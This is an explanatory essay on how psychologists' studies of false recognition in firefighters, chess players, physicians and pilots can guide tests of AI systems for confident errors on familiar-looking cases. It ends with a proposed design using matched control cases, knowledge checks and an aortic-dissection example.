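# Testing expert-seeming AI systems for confident errors on cases that look familiar but are not

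## How experts recognise situations, and why a false match gives no warning

Experienced professionals, such as firefighters, nurses, pilots and doctors, often decide what to do by recognising a situation as a familiar type. This method is fast and usually right. It goes wrong when an unusual case resembles a familiar type but needs a different response. The expert then does what normally works and feels no doubt. AI systems trained on very large numbers of examples may make the same error. Psychologists have studied the human version for decades, and most of the ideas needed to test a machine for it come from their work.

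Someone who has put out a few small kitchen fires with water has stored a *prototype*, a familiar type of situation together with its usual response. A pan of burning oil looks like another small fire, but water thrown on it flashes to steam and scatters the oil. The pan is a *look-alike case*, and the oil is its *decisive feature*, the detail that makes the usual response wrong. If the person feels no less sure than usual and throws the water without giving a warning or asking for help, the mistake is a *silent failure*.

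### The recognition-primed decision model

Gary Klein, a psychologist who studies how people decide under working conditions, based one of the best-known accounts of this kind of decision on interviews with fire commanders. In *Making Decisions in Natural Environments* (1997), Klein recounts that the commanders reported making no comparisons between options, although his team had expected them to narrow the choice to two and compare those when short of time. The study covered more than 30 incidents and 156 decision points, and the commanders made over 80% of the decisions in less than a minute.

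Klein called the result the recognition-primed decision model and set it out in a chapter of *Decision Making in Action* (1993), which Klein, Orasanu and colleagues edited. In the model, cues such as where smoke is coming out of a building evoke a prototype. Klein had expected commanders to recall a particular earlier fire, but they could rarely name one; years of fires had merged into a general sense of what is typical. Once commanders recognise the prototype, they grasp four things more or less at once: which goals are realistic, which cues deserve attention, what to expect next, and what one normally does. The commander then imagines taking that usual action in the current building. If the imagined action works, the commander orders it. If it runs into trouble, the commander adapts it or, if no change will fix it, considers the next most typical action. The aim is to find the first option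 that works, not necessarily the best one.

The commander also expects certain things to happen next, which provides a second check besides imagination. If they don't happen, that is a sign that the commander has misread the situation. But in the simplest version of the model, the person recognises the situation and acts without the imagining step. Klein thinks this is probably the most common case.

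In one of Klein's incidents, a commander misread a fire and then recovered. The commander arrived at a four-storey apartment building, saw no smoke from the front, and then saw through a basement window that the laundry chute was on fire. It looked like a vertical shaft fire that had just started, so the commander thought there was time to put it out and sent crews to the first and second floors to hose it from above. The crews reported that the fire had already passed the second floor. Back at the front, the commander saw smoke coming from under the eaves, worked out that the fire had reached the top floor and pushed smoke along the corridor, and switched from fighting the fire to getting people out. Everyone escaped, though the fire gutted the building. The first order was wrong, even though it was confident and looked sensible. The tenants were saved because the commander had a specific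 expectation, that the crews would get above the fire, and the crews were able to report in time that it had failed.

In the first study, Klein's team classed 80% of decision points as recognitional, including trivial ones. On non-routine command decisions, the figure was 58% for expert fire commanders and 46% for novices. It was 42% for tank platoon leaders in their first days of training, and 60% for design engineers who were under no time pressure. The coding was biased against Klein's model, because any sign that someone had compared two options counted as analysis. However, much of this evidence rests on people's own accounts of their thinking. Klein grants that people may compare options without being aware of it, but replies that the burden of proof is on whoever thinks they did, which seems to dismiss the problem a little too quickly. Still, the argument about false matches needs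 only the weaker claim that a single response usually comes to mind first, which Klein's most prominent critic accepts.

### When a first impression deserves trust

The critic was Daniel Kahneman, a psychologist who had spent his career running experiments in which confident judgments turned out to be wrong. He and Klein expected to disagree but mostly agreed. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), they adopt a definition of intuition from Herbert Simon, an early researcher on chess skill, in which the situation provides a cue, the cue gives the expert access to something in memory, and the memory holds the answer. "Intuition is nothing more and nothing less than recognition," Simon wrote. A nurse who senses that an infant is gravely ill is, in principle, doing the same thing as a small child who recognises a dog.

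If intuition is recognition, it can be skilled only where there is something to recognise. Kahneman and Klein set two conditions for skilled intuition. The environment must offer valid cues, meaning that what a person can observe is reliably related to what happens next. The person must also have a real chance to learn those cues through long practice with quick, clear feedback. Firefighting and newborn care meet the first condition fairly well, but stock picking meets it poorly because prices already reflect public information. Feedback can also teach the wrong lesson. Kahneman and Klein retell the story of an early twentieth-century physician who had hunches about which patients were about to develop typhoid. He checked each hunch by feeling the patient's tongue with unwashed hands, which spread the disease and made his hunches come true.

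This scheme is hard to apply to look-alike cases, because both conditions can hold for a field as a whole but fail for the case at hand. Kahneman and Klein mention firefighters in a skyscraper where the heat shielding on the structural supports had suffered unexpected damage. The firefighters were generally skilled but had had no opportunity to learn this kind of fire. Kahneman and Klein call this unevenness "fractionated expertise" and believe it is the rule in professional life. So a person's or machine's strong record in a field doesn't show how far to trust their next judgment if the case is of a kind the record doesn't contain.

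### Why nothing feels wrong

It is hard to find a step in Klein's model that should warn a person that a look-alike case is a false match. The case shares most of its cues with the prototype, so the person recalls the prototype and the usual action. They then attend to the cues that usually matter, which may not include the decisive feature. Imagining the action helps only if they include that feature in the imagined scene, and someone who hasn't noticed it won't. Their expectations can still expose the error if events contradict them early enough.

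Klein's chapter has an example of the imagining step going wrong. An Israeli general had to judge the intent of an off-course Libyan airliner that had appeared to be about to land and had then fled west. He tried to imagine a legitimate pilot doing this, couldn't, took this as evidence of hostile purpose, and had the plane forced down. It was a passenger flight that had lost its way. Klein finds it hard to name a better strategy even in hindsight, and perhaps there wasn't one. But a person imagines with the same experience that produced the first impression, so imagining is not an independent check on that impression.

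The feeling of confidence doesn't help much either. Kahneman and Klein conclude that no subjective marker separates correct intuitions from those produced by a poor shortcut. How sure a person feels often depends on how well the pieces of information agree with one another, whatever their quality, so flimsy, repetitive evidence can produce more confidence than it deserves. A look-alike case is well suited to producing this overconfidence because nearly all its details agree.

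People often don't check the first answer that comes to mind, even when they could. Kahneman and Klein cite a well-known puzzle that asks for the price of a ball when a bat and the ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Ten cents comes to mind at once. Adding the two prices shows that this is wrong (the ball costs five cents), yet about half the students at universities like MIT and Princeton gave the wrong answer, as did up to 90% at less selective universities.

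This seems to conflict with another observation in the same paper, that Klein's experts often do notice when a case is strange. Some physicians have a knack for sensing that a patient fits no familiar category, and they stop and search for the real diagnosis. The paper reconciles the two observations by separating the ability to spot an anomaly, which is a broken pattern in the world, from the ability to doubt a judgment, which requires detecting something about where that judgment came from. People, including experts, seem to be bad at the second.

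Noticing that a detail doesn't fit is therefore different from doubting one's own judgement, and anyone running a test should record the two separately, because either can occur without the other. A doctor may notice an odd laboratory value, explain it away and stay certain of the diagnosis. Another may feel uneasy without being able to point to anything odd. A test that collects only confidence ratings would miss what the first doctor noticed, and one that looks only for mentions of the odd detail would miss the second doctor's unease. A person also won't see that something is out of place if the decisive feature looks ordinary in its setting, as cooking oil does in a kitchen.

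### Good rules in the wrong place

The psychologist James Reason reached a similar view by classifying errors and studying accidents. Reason's *The Nature and Varieties of Human Error*, a chapter of *The Human Contribution*, defines a slip as an action that departs from what the person meant to do, and a mistake as an action that follows a bad plan exactly. People make one kind of mistake when they meet what appears to be a problem they have trained for and misapply a normally good rule. This is another reason a false match gives no warning. People can notice a slip because their action differs from their intention, but when they misapply a rule they do what they intended, so they have no such difference to notice.

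James Reason distinguishes misapplied rules from missing knowledge. A physician who uses the wrong formula to adjust an antibiotic dose for a patient with kidney disease has made a rule-based mistake. A junior doctor who doesn't adjust the dose, because they don't know kidney disease requires it, has made a knowledge-based mistake. Both mistakes produce a wrong dose, and a test that can't distinguish them will count ignorance as false recognition, even though the two need different remedies.

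Reason's 1990 taxonomy, which the University of New Mexico's *Patient Safety and Quality Improvement* reproduces, lists several headings under the misapplication of good rules. A "first exception" is the first case in which a trusted rule fails. "Countersigns" are cues that the rule does not apply, so a decisive feature is a countersign; "nonsigns" are irrelevant details that can obscure it. "Rule strength" grows each time a rule works, and a stronger rule needs less of a match to trigger it. The person with the best record is therefore, in one respect, the most exposed to this kind of error. *Behind Human Error* (Woods, Johannesen and colleagues, 1994) includes among its basic premises that the same factors govern expertise and error.

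Reason observed that the same situations keep leading different people to the same errors, and calls these situations error traps. This may be Reason's most useful observation for testers, because they could not otherwise write a case in advance and predict which wrong answer it would produce.

### The USS Vincennes

On 3 July 1988 the USS Vincennes, an American cruiser in the Persian Gulf, shot down Iran Air Flight 655, an Airbus on a scheduled flight from Bandar Abbas to Dubai, killing about 290 people. Officers on Aegis cruisers like the Vincennes seem to work mainly by recognition. Klein cites a study of real air-defence incidents in which they compared options less than 5% of the time. The main source on the shootdown is the U.S. Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988), for which Rear Admiral William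 Fogarty's team checked the crew's testimony against the ship's data tapes.

The crew of the Vincennes had reasons to expect an attack. Iran had recently moved F-14 fighters to Bandar Abbas, an airfield shared by military and civil aircraft, and intelligence had warned of trouble over the 4 July weekend. The ship was already fighting Iranian gunboats when the airliner took off, 27 minutes late, and headed towards it. About three minutes later, the sailor in charge of identification briefly saw a military-type transponder code that the crew associated with Iranian F-14s. He reported a possible F-14, and a colleague put that label on the large screen. The crew could interpret most of the information that came in afterwards as signs of an attack.

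| What reached the crew | How it fitted an attacking F-14 | What the investigators found |
|---|---|---|
| A momentary military transponder code | Iranian F-14s had used it | It probably came from a military aircraft on the ground at Bandar Abbas; the airliner sent only a code of the type civil aircraft use |
| A course straight towards the ship | An attack run | The normal route to Dubai |
| A track 3 to 4 miles off the centre of the air corridor | Airliners usually kept to the centre line | The corridor was 20 miles wide |
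| No reply to radio warnings | Hostile intent | The pilot was probably too busy climbing out to monitor the distress frequency |
| No radar emissions | F-14s can fly with their radar off | No American ship detected the airliner's weather radar |
| Spoken reports of falling altitude and rising speed | A dive at the ship | The airliner climbed throughout, at a steady 380 knots or so near the end |

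There were also contrary cues. The ship's system showed the civil-type code and the steady climb throughout. One officer jumped up and told the captain, Will Rogers, that this was a "possible COMAIR" (a commercial aircraft), and Rogers raised a hand to acknowledge it. On the nearby USS Sides, two sailors thought the track was an Iranian pilgrim flight, and their captain judged it no threat.

The sailor coordinating the air picture kept reporting that the plane was descending, although the console at that position would have shown it climbing. Navy medical specialists suggested "scenario fulfillment", in which a person with no doubt that an F-14 is attacking may reject what doesn't fit and misperceive the rest. Fogarty's team also allowed for more ordinary explanations, such as the sailor calling out ranges that others heard as altitudes. Rogers's air-defence adviser passed the descent on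 as fact without looking at another console, directly in front, that would have contradicted it. After the engagement, Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, at first described a plane that was diving and outside its air corridor, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate*.

False recognition accounts well for the conviction of the people closest to the air picture, and it fits what Kahneman and Klein wrote about consistency. Rogers was hearing several reports that agreed partly because they went back to one stray code and one sailor's readings. The senior officers who reviewed the Department of Defense investigation disagreed about how much the mistaken reports affected the order to fire. Crowe argued that without the F-14 label the contact would have remained "unidentified assumed hostile", and that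 the crew would probably have done the same thing in the time they had. General George Crist, who headed the regional command, thought the last report of a descent may have been pivotal. If Crowe is right, the false match shaped the crew's beliefs but had little effect on their actions.

Other causes also contributed. Rogers had about three minutes and 40 seconds between first hearing of the threat and deciding, and he spent much of it on the gunboats. Stress surely made errors more likely, though Reason holds that it is neither necessary nor sufficient for an error. Expectation probably contributed more, since it determined which prototype came to mind most readily. The first military code was also bad data, which would have misled even a perfect recogniser. There was some warning, since one officer spoke up, and Rogers held fire at 20 miles, the range at which he had said he would shoot,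 because there was no electronic confirmation. Hindsight can also distort how we judge the case, because the climb looks decisive to anyone who knows what the aircraft was.

A single incident can't separate causes that all acted within the same seven minutes. Separating them requires pairs of cases that differ in one detail, tested outside combat.

### The same ideas in machine learning

In machine learning, a system's *training distribution* is the range of cases its training examples came from, including how common each kind was. A case is *out-of-distribution* if it comes from a different range, such as a night-time photograph for a system trained only on daylight ones. Look-alike cases need not be out-of-distribution. For example, a language model learns from so much text that its training data very likely includes many warnings against putting water on burning oil.

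*Calibration* is the match between stated confidence and how often answers are right. If a well-calibrated forecaster gives 70% confidence to each of a hundred answers, about seventy should be correct. Good overall calibration can completely hide confident errors on look-alikes, the cases that matter here. Suppose a system answers 1,000 cases with 99% confidence each, and gets the 990 ordinary cases right and the ten look-alikes wrong. Its calibration is perfect because 99% of its answers are right, even though it was 99% confident in every wrong answer.

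A *reasoning model* is a language model trained to write out intermediate steps before it answers. In principle, the model could use those steps to make the kind of check that Klein's commanders made in their heads, but it could equally well use them to elaborate on the first match.

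## What tests of human experts have found

Psychologists separate false recognition from other causes of error by changing one detail of a problem and seeing whether people still give the familiar answer. They have done this with students, chess masters and physicians, and less strictly with airline pilots.

The method goes back to Abraham Luchins, a psychologist who in 1942 asked people to measure out water using three jugs. Suppose the jugs hold 23, 49 and 3 litres and the target is 20. The long method is to fill the largest jug, pour off 23 litres, then pour off 3 litres twice. The short method is to fill the 23-litre jug and pour off 3. Luchins first gave people five problems that taught them the long method, then two that either method could solve. Over 80% kept to the long method. In the next problem only the short method worked, and 64% failed to solve it. In a comparison group that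 had skipped the first five problems, 5% failed, as Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet report in *Inflexibility of Experts* (2008).

When a familiar solution keeps people from finding a better or correct one, psychologists call it the *Einstellung effect*, from a German word for a mental set. Luchins's last problem is a look-alike case, because the familiar method gives a wrong result. But many of the people who failed said that the problem had no solution, so they knew that something was wrong. Five practice problems also hardly make anyone an expert, so the experiment couldn't show whether years of experience make the effect worse or better.

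### A chess problem that masters fail

Merim Bilalić, Peter McLeod and Fernand Gobet studied that question in chess players, whose official ratings measure skill unusually exactly. They showed each player a position with two ways to force checkmate. One was the "smothered mate", a five-move sequence in which a player sacrifices the queen to lure an enemy piece onto the king's escape square. Young players learn it early and remember it. The other took three moves but was less familiar. The researchers asked players to think aloud as they looked for the shortest win, with no time limit. Players who missed the three-move mate then saw the same position with one black bishop on a different square, which ruled out the smothered mate but still allowed the shorter one.

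| Players (number) | Standard deviations above the average rated player | Found the short mate with the familiar one available | Found it with the familiar one removed | Other experts' prediction for the first position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grandmasters (6) | 5.5 | 100% | – | – |
| International Masters (6) | 5 | 50% | 100% | 86% |
| Masters (11) | 4 | 18% | 100% | 74% |
| Candidate Masters (11) | 3 | 0% | 100% | 59% |
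| Class A (8) | 2 | – | 63% | – |
| Class B (8) | 1 | – | 13% | – |
| Class C (8) | 0 | – | 0% | – |

Every player who had missed the short mate found it once the bishop had moved, so they were all capable of solving the first position. The altered position is a *knowledge check*, a version that needs the same answer but lacks the features that suggest the familiar response. In an earlier chess experiment, Pertti Saariluoma did not retest the players who failed in this way, so they might have missed the better solution because the familiar one distracted them or because they didn't know it.

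Having already studied almost the same position seems to have made the knowledge check harder for the players rather than easier. Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet report in *The Mechanism of the Einstellung (Set) Effect* (2010) that players who saw only the altered position found the mate in 37 seconds, while players of similar skill who had first struggled with the original needed 78.

Comparing the masters with the weaker players in the table's last three rows gives a measure of the effect's size. When the familiar mate was available, the masters did about as well as players three standard deviations weaker did without it. A player that much weaker than their opponent has almost no chance of winning. The groups were small (50% of the International Masters is three people), so the exact figure deserves little weight. But Bilalić and colleagues found a gap of about the same size in a second experiment,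 in which other players had five minutes to find the best move in each of several positions. On the four harder positions, International Masters and Grandmasters found the best move 92% of the time, Masters 69% and Candidate Masters 35%.

Twelve other strong players made the predictions in the last column. They saw both solutions before guessing how many of their peers would find the shorter one, and one of them said "No Master would miss" it. Their guesses for the second experiment were closer but still too high, at 97%, 89% and 73%. People who write test cases also know the answers in advance. Knowing an answer seems to make people poor judges of how hard it is to find, so it is safer to try the cases on people who don't know it.

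### What the players looked at

All the players in the first experiment noticed the smothered mate first and then looked for something shorter. Those who found the short mate took a median of 7 to 10 seconds. Those who missed it searched for 8 or 9 seconds before settling on the smothered mate. Bilalić and colleagues conclude that the players who missed it tried just as hard, but weaker players need longer to find it. Candidate Masters took two minutes on average to find the same mate on the altered position, yet they gave up after eight seconds when they already had a good answer. Some of the effect may therefore come from stopping too soon.

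Eye movements suggest that the players also searched poorly. Bilalić and colleagues recorded where two new groups of Candidate Masters looked as they worked. None of those given the original position found the short mate. They said they were searching for alternatives, but they looked mostly at the squares that mattered for the smothered mate and spent little time on those that mattered for the shorter one. The players given the altered position first looked at relevant and irrelevant squares about equally, then settled on the relevant ones shortly before they announced the answer.

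Bilalić and colleagues argue that a familiar pattern, once active, directs attention to whatever fits it. The person then finds more and more support for their first idea and becomes surer of it, while sincerely believing that they are searching with an open mind. The researchers also suggest that the same mechanism underlies many other biases, from scientists discounting awkward data to people seeing a black three of hearts as red. The chess recordings don't establish this broader claim, but they do show that a tester can't rely on someone's statement that they considered other answers.

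### Why stronger players resist

Like everyone else, the Grandmasters saw the smothered mate first, but they then found a shorter mate. In the second experiment, the best move sometimes came to mind at once, and this happened more often for stronger players. The top group saw it immediately in half of their attempts, Masters in a quarter and Candidate Masters in 9%. When players didn't see it immediately, the stronger ones were also more likely to find it later. On three of the positions, the top group did so in 11 of 12 such attempts, Masters in 13 of 24 and Candidate Masters in 11 of 32.

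This is hard to reconcile with James Reason's idea that a rule gains strength each time it works, which would make the most experienced people the most likely to apply it where it doesn't fit. Bilalić and colleagues argue that the best players also know the rarer pattern better, so it comes to mind in the few seconds they spend checking. If they are right, detailed knowledge of the exceptions protects an expert more than a general habit of caution does.

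Resistance to the effect also depends on how hard the problem is. The second experiment included a fifth, easier position, on which every expert found the best move. Fewer than half of the average club players did, although all of them found it in the version without the familiar move. The effect seems to appear when a person can find the better answer, but not easily. If a strong player or AI system makes no errors on a set of look-alike cases, the cases may have been too easy.

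The third experiment is less well known but in some ways more useful to a tester. It used twelve specialists in one line of play and three positions from it:

1. A standard plan, which starts with a pawn push, works.
2. A bishop stands on a different square, and the plan fails.
3. The bishop is still on that square, but a knight has also moved, and the plan works again.

All twelve players solved the first two positions, which specialists know. In the third, four of the five Grandmasters found the plan, but none of the seven other players did. Most of those seven mentioned the plan but rejected it. They had learned the exception so well that it had become a prototype itself ("bishop there, so don't push"), and they applied it where it no longer held.

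Position 2 is a *control case*, the ordinary version of a look-alike case, where the familiar response is right. Position 3 is the look-alike case, and the knight is its decisive feature. Position 1 is a partial knowledge check, since it calls for the same pawn push without the misleading bishop. It doesn't show that the players could work out what the knight's move changed, and some may have failed because they couldn't. The result also suggests a risk in fixing errors one at a time, because a person who has learned to spot an exception may start seeing it where it doesn't apply.

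### When the familiar move is a blunder

The smothered mate in the first experiment still won the game, and was wrong only because the instructions asked for the shortest win. The chess result may not carry over to cases where the usual response does harm, such as throwing water on burning oil.

In *The Mechanisms and Boundary Conditions of the Einstellung Effect in Chess* (2013), Heather Sheridan and Eyal Reingold gave 17 experts and 17 unrated club players four chess positions. Each looked like a position with a well-known checkmate, but one of Black's pieces prevented the mate. In one position the familiar move was still good, though not the best, and eight players in each group chose it. In the other three it was a blunder, which no expert played and most club players avoided.

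Sheridan and Reingold suggest that when the familiar move is a blunder, players who think a few moves ahead see it fail and look for another, whereas when it is merely good, they have no reason to look. The eye movements fit this explanation. Players in both groups looked at the familiar area within the first second. Those who later chose the good-but-not-best move kept looking there throughout, but on the blunder positions the players' attention gradually moved away.

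This result calls for some caution because it compares one position with three, and the single position always came first. Bilalić and colleagues' second experiment also included a position in which the familiar move loses by force, and it produced their worst scores. Only 75% of the top group, 67% of Masters and 13% of Candidate Masters found the best move, though the others did not necessarily all play the losing one. Performance probably depends on how easily a player can see that the familiar move fails before committing to it.

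Even in the position where the familiar move was good, some players were plainly mistaken about it. Two of the eight experts and four of the eight club players who chose it had not ruled out that it led to checkmate. This mistake is much closer to a silent failure than settling for a second-best move is.

Results from chess may also understate how common false matches are in other fields, since everything a player needs is on the board and the rules never change. A physician can't work through the consequences of a diagnosis the way a player can with a move, and may not find out it is wrong until the patient gets worse.

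### Misleading findings in diagnosis

Sílvia Mamede, a researcher in Rotterdam who studies how physicians reason, has led many of the medical experiments. In *Why Do Doctors Make Mistakes?* (2014), 72 residents (qualified doctors training in a specialty) each diagnosed twelve written cases. The experimenters began some cases and ended others with a finding that doctors strongly associate with one disease but that had nothing to do with the patient's actual problem. They left this finding out of the remaining cases.

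In complex cases without the misleading finding, the residents diagnosed 43% correctly. When the finding came at the end, they diagnosed 36% correctly, a difference small enough to be chance. When it came at the beginning, they diagnosed only 18% correctly, half as many as when they read the same facts with the finding at the end. An early finding can suggest a prototype before the reader has seen any evidence against it.

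The version without the misleading finding serves as a knowledge check for the group as a whole. The residents got 18% of the complex cases right and 82% wrong when the finding came first, but they still got 57% wrong when it was absent. Only the extra 25 points can fairly be attributed to the misleading finding. A tester who reported the 82% alone would count many errors caused by ordinary difficulty as false recognition.

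A fall in accuracy also doesn't show which wrong answers people gave. In *Exploring the role of salient distracting clinical features* (2012), an analysis of an earlier experiment, Mamede and colleagues had five internists trace each error to the features of the case that seemed to have caused it. The 34 residents in the experiment had diagnosed four cases quickly and four by a structured re-examination of the findings. Re-examination raised the average number of correct diagnoses from 1.71 to 2.09 out of four and cut the average number of errors caused by distracting features from 0.85 to 0.47. Both changes were 0.38, so the whole gain may have come from avoiding those errors. Fifty medical students who used the same method did not improve, perhaps because they didn't know which findings should have changed their minds.

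### Cases that resemble a recent one

In Mamede's best-known design, participants see the wrong answer before the test. In *Effect of availability bias and reflective reasoning on diagnostic accuracy* (2010), 36 residents first judged the diagnoses given for six cases. They then diagnosed eight new cases, four of which looked like cases they had just seen but had different diagnoses. This was meant to produce *availability bias*, the tendency to think a diagnosis more likely because it comes easily to mind.

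As expected, the second-year residents scored lower on the similar-looking cases (1.55 out of four) than on the others (2.19), and they gave the earlier diagnosis about twice as often when they had recently seen it. When they went back over the similar-looking cases in a structured way, their score rose to 2.03. The first-year residents showed the opposite pattern, scoring 2.03 on the similar-looking cases and 1.42 on the others. One possible explanation is that second-year residents know just enough to make a false match, but each group had only 18 people, and there was no effect in the sample as a whole.

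Later experiments have given mixed results. Staal, Alsma and colleagues (2021), in *The relationship between time to diagnose and diagnostic accuracy*, used Mamede's method with 117 residents in the Netherlands and the United States. Residents who had first seen a similar case did not give that case's diagnosis significantly more often. For *The effect of prior experience on diagnostic reasoning* (2020), Monteiro, Sherbino and colleagues wrote cases that fitted two diagnoses equally well, such as pneumonia and a clot in the lung, and tested whether a recent example of one would lead participants to favour it. It didn't for emergency residents or senior emergency physicians. Medical students became somewhat more accurate after a related case, perhaps because it reminded them of both possibilities.

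Mamede's later experiments suggest that the results disagree partly because the effect depends on what a physician knows. In *Specific Disease Knowledge as Predictor of Susceptibility to Availability Bias* (2020), Mamede, Goeijenbier and colleagues gave 62 residents a separate test after the diagnoses. The residents saw a disease on the screen, then 24 findings one at a time, and had up to two seconds to decide whether each finding belonged to the disease. The researchers scored only the findings that distinguish similar diseases. On look-alike cases that followed a misleading example, the higher-scoring half gave the diagnosis it suggested an average of 0.35 times out of four, compared with 0.97 for the lower-scoring half. Without the misleading example, the two halves hardly differed.

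An experiment in eight Brazilian teaching hospitals makes it less likely that a correlation like that reflects general ability. *‘Immunising’ physicians against availability bias in diagnostic reasoning* (2020), by Mamede, de Carvalho-Filho and colleagues, describes how 91 residents were trained on diseases that cause either jaundice or chronic diarrhoea. The residents listed the findings for and against each possible diagnosis, picked out those that separated one disease from another, and compared their lists with experts' lists. A week later, after seeing a misleading example, residents who had trained on the relevant diseases scored 0.40 out of 1 on the look-alike cases, while those who had trained on the other set scored 0.24. On cases with no misleading example beforehand, the training made no clear difference. Earlier courses that taught doctors about bias in general had largely failed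 to change their diagnoses.

Neither experiment found a reliable effect of the misleading example across all its participants, so a single recent case probably has only a weak influence on diagnosis. But a case seen a few minutes earlier is a poor substitute for a prototype built over years of experience, and residents in these experiments sometimes mistook one disease for its look-alike without any misleading example. The mixed results therefore leave open how much harm such a prototype can cause.

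### How sure physicians are when they are wrong

When 118 general internists in the United States diagnosed four written cases online, they got 55.3% of the easier ones right but only 5.8% of the harder ones. Their average confidence fell only from 7.2 to 6.4 out of 10, which fits Kahneman and Klein's view that confidence is a poor guide to whether a judgement is right. More confident physicians also asked for fewer additional tests, so their overconfidence could have stopped them from finding the error. However, the physicians asked for reference materials more often on the harder cases, which was a partial warning sign.

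These cases were hard, but they weren't built to resemble something else, so we can learn little from them about false recognition. Staal and colleagues' misleading examples had no reliable overall effect, but there is a little evidence in four cases they looked at more closely, where residents gave the planted diagnosis somewhat more often after the example. In those cases, residents who gave the correct diagnosis were 63% confident on average, compared with 54% for those who gave the planted one and 47% for those who made some other error. Correct answers and planted errors both took 115 seconds, while other errors took 136.

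Only 28 residents gave a planted diagnosis, and none of these differences met the researchers' threshold for significance. If the pattern is real, a false match feels more like a correct answer than an ordinary mistake does, but not exactly like one. Across all the cases, residents were about 12 percentage points more confident when they were right than when they were wrong. Their confidence is therefore of some use, but it can't be relied on to fall far enough to stop them from acting on a wrong diagnosis.

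### Emergencies without warning

Airline pilots practise emergencies repeatedly, but often in a predictable form. *How prepared is your pilot to deal with an emergency?*, a 2015 news summary, describes an experiment that tested whether this training prepares crews for real emergencies. Steve Casner, a research psychologist at NASA, and the airline pilots Richard Geven and Kent Williams found that pilots had substantial difficulty applying procedures they had already learned when an emergency surprised them.

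Later simulator work also found that student and general-aviation pilots handled engine failures and aerodynamic stalls worse when they didn't expect them. Their eye movements suggested that their attention had narrowed during the surprise engine failure, and that they hadn't recognised what was happening during the surprise stall. Pilots who practised with unpredictable and varied scenarios coped better with a later surprise than pilots who practised with predictable ones, although the two groups did about equally well on the control tests.

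In a look-alike case, a person recognises something that isn't there, whereas these pilots failed to recognise a real stall in time. The stall procedure was still the right response. Being startled can also spoil a response that the pilot would otherwise have got right. The results are still relevant to testing, because when people know that an emergency is coming, and roughly which one, the test measures whether they can carry out the procedure but hardly measures whether they would have recognised the need for it.

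### Building a test from these experiments

The first method to borrow is the matched control, with cases similar enough that a single detail changes the answer. The three chess positions were well matched in this way. Many of the medical experiments compared the same cases with and without a misleading example beforehand. This isolates the effect of the example well, but it doesn't show that the person would have handled the ordinary disease correctly. A tester of look-alike cases also needs to check this, because someone who gets the ordinary version wrong has no working prototype to misapply.

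Ideally, the same person should take both the test and the knowledge check, as the chess players did. Group averages, like the 43% in Mamede's complex cases, can show how much of the error comes from ordinary difficulty, but not which individual errors do. The check should also come after the look-alike case, or at least well apart from it, because it could give the answer away.

Hiding a test's purpose from its subjects takes some work. Sheridan and Reingold mixed their four test positions with eight ordinary ones. Mamede and colleagues added unrelated cases and presented the misleading examples and the diagnostic test as two separate studies. Two physicians then scored the answers without knowing which group they came from. Bilalić and colleagues told their players to find the shortest win, which hinted that a shorter one might exist. Most of the masters missed it despite the hint, which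 makes the result stronger. But if subjects do well after such a hint, a tester cannot know how they would have done without it.

These experiments were weakest at measuring confidence. None of them combined a confidence rating with a matched control, a knowledge check and a hidden purpose, so they don't show how often an expert who knows the right answer gives the familiar wrong one and feels sure of it. Staal and colleagues came close, but they asked for ratings only after the residents had finished all the cases, so the ratings may reflect second thoughts. It would be better to ask for a rating right after each answer, on ordinary cases as well as look-alikes, and not to allow changes afterwards. Even then, people who expect the question may doubt themselves more than they would at work.

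## Deciding what counts as this failure

A tester who wants to count silent failures on look-alike cases has to tell them apart from other wrong answers. Four conditions do this. The solver, whether a person or an AI system:

1. answers the control case correctly,
2. passes the knowledge check,
3. gives the prototype's usual answer to the look-alike case, and
4. signals no doubt about that answer.

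Published definitions can be looser. *MedEinst* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of paired medical cases for language models, counts an Einstellung error whenever a model diagnoses the control case correctly and repeats that diagnosis on the altered case. This covers only the first and third conditions, so the count can include cases where the model didn't know the second disease well enough or was openly unsure.

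### One patient in three versions

An aortic dissection is a tear in the inner wall of the body's main artery. It can feel much like a heart attack, and doctors sometimes mistake it for one. Schönbeck, Björkelund and colleagues (2025), in *A missed diagnosis of acute aortic syndrome*, searched the records of 630,275 emergency visits in southern Sweden for dissections and closely related conditions. They found 98 cases, 16 of which the emergency departments had missed. In seven of those 16, the doctors' working diagnosis was a heart attack or a similar blockage. The confusion is dangerous because some heart-attack patients receive a drug that dissolves blood clots. According to *A successfully thrombolysed acute inferior myocardial infarction*, most dissection patients in earlier reports who received such a drug died of bleeding.

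Suppose a patient arrives at a small hospital that normally treats heart attacks with clot-dissolving drugs, because any centre that could reopen a blocked artery with a catheter is too far away. The patient has already had a chest scan to look for a clot in the lungs. The solver reads the notes and says what to do first.

| Version | Symptoms and heart trace | Scan report | Right first step |
|---|---|---|---|
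| Control case | Crushing chest pain, trace typical of a heart attack | No clot in the lungs, aorta normal | Give the clot-dissolving drug |
| Look-alike case | The same | No clot in the lungs, tear in the aorta | Withhold the drug and call a heart surgeon |
| Knowledge check | Sudden back pain, normal trace | No clot in the lungs, tear in the aorta | Withhold the drug and call a heart surgeon |

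The question is about treatment rather than diagnosis because a dissection can itself block an artery to the heart. In that case, "heart attack" would be partly correct, but the drug would still be the wrong treatment.

### What each condition rules out

A solver that doesn't give the drug in the control case lacks the habit that the look-alike case is supposed to trigger. But a right answer on the control and a wrong one on the look-alike may be due to chance, because language models can answer the same question differently each time. *BAIT* (2026), a test of whether models can spot wording that biases readers, found such variation even with the models' randomness setting at zero. A model that errs at random on one answer in ten, whatever the version, would get the first two conditions right and the look-alike wrong in about 8 sets out of 100 (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.1), without any false recognition.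 Running every version several times exposes these random errors, because they occur about as often on the control as on the look-alike.

The knowledge check rules out ignorance, because a solver that can't recognise a dissection from the scan report, or doesn't know what to do about one, will fail the check as well as the look-alike case. Woods and colleagues call knowledge that people have but don't call to mind when they need it "inert knowledge". They describe an anaesthetist who could explain afterwards what had been driving a patient's urine output but hadn't used that knowledge during the operation. But the check must require the same step as the look-alike case. Asking whether clot-dissolving drugs are safe in a dissection would be too easy, since the question names the disease.

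Wu, Xue and colleagues (2026) ran the easier kind of check in *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?*. The title refers to a question about whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away. Some models recommend walking because it is so close, although the car has to be there. When the researchers asked four models about the relevant fact on its own, each model corrected more than 90% of its rechecked failures. But the researchers rechecked only answers that had already mentioned the problem, so the result is little evidence about failures in which the model never mentioned it.

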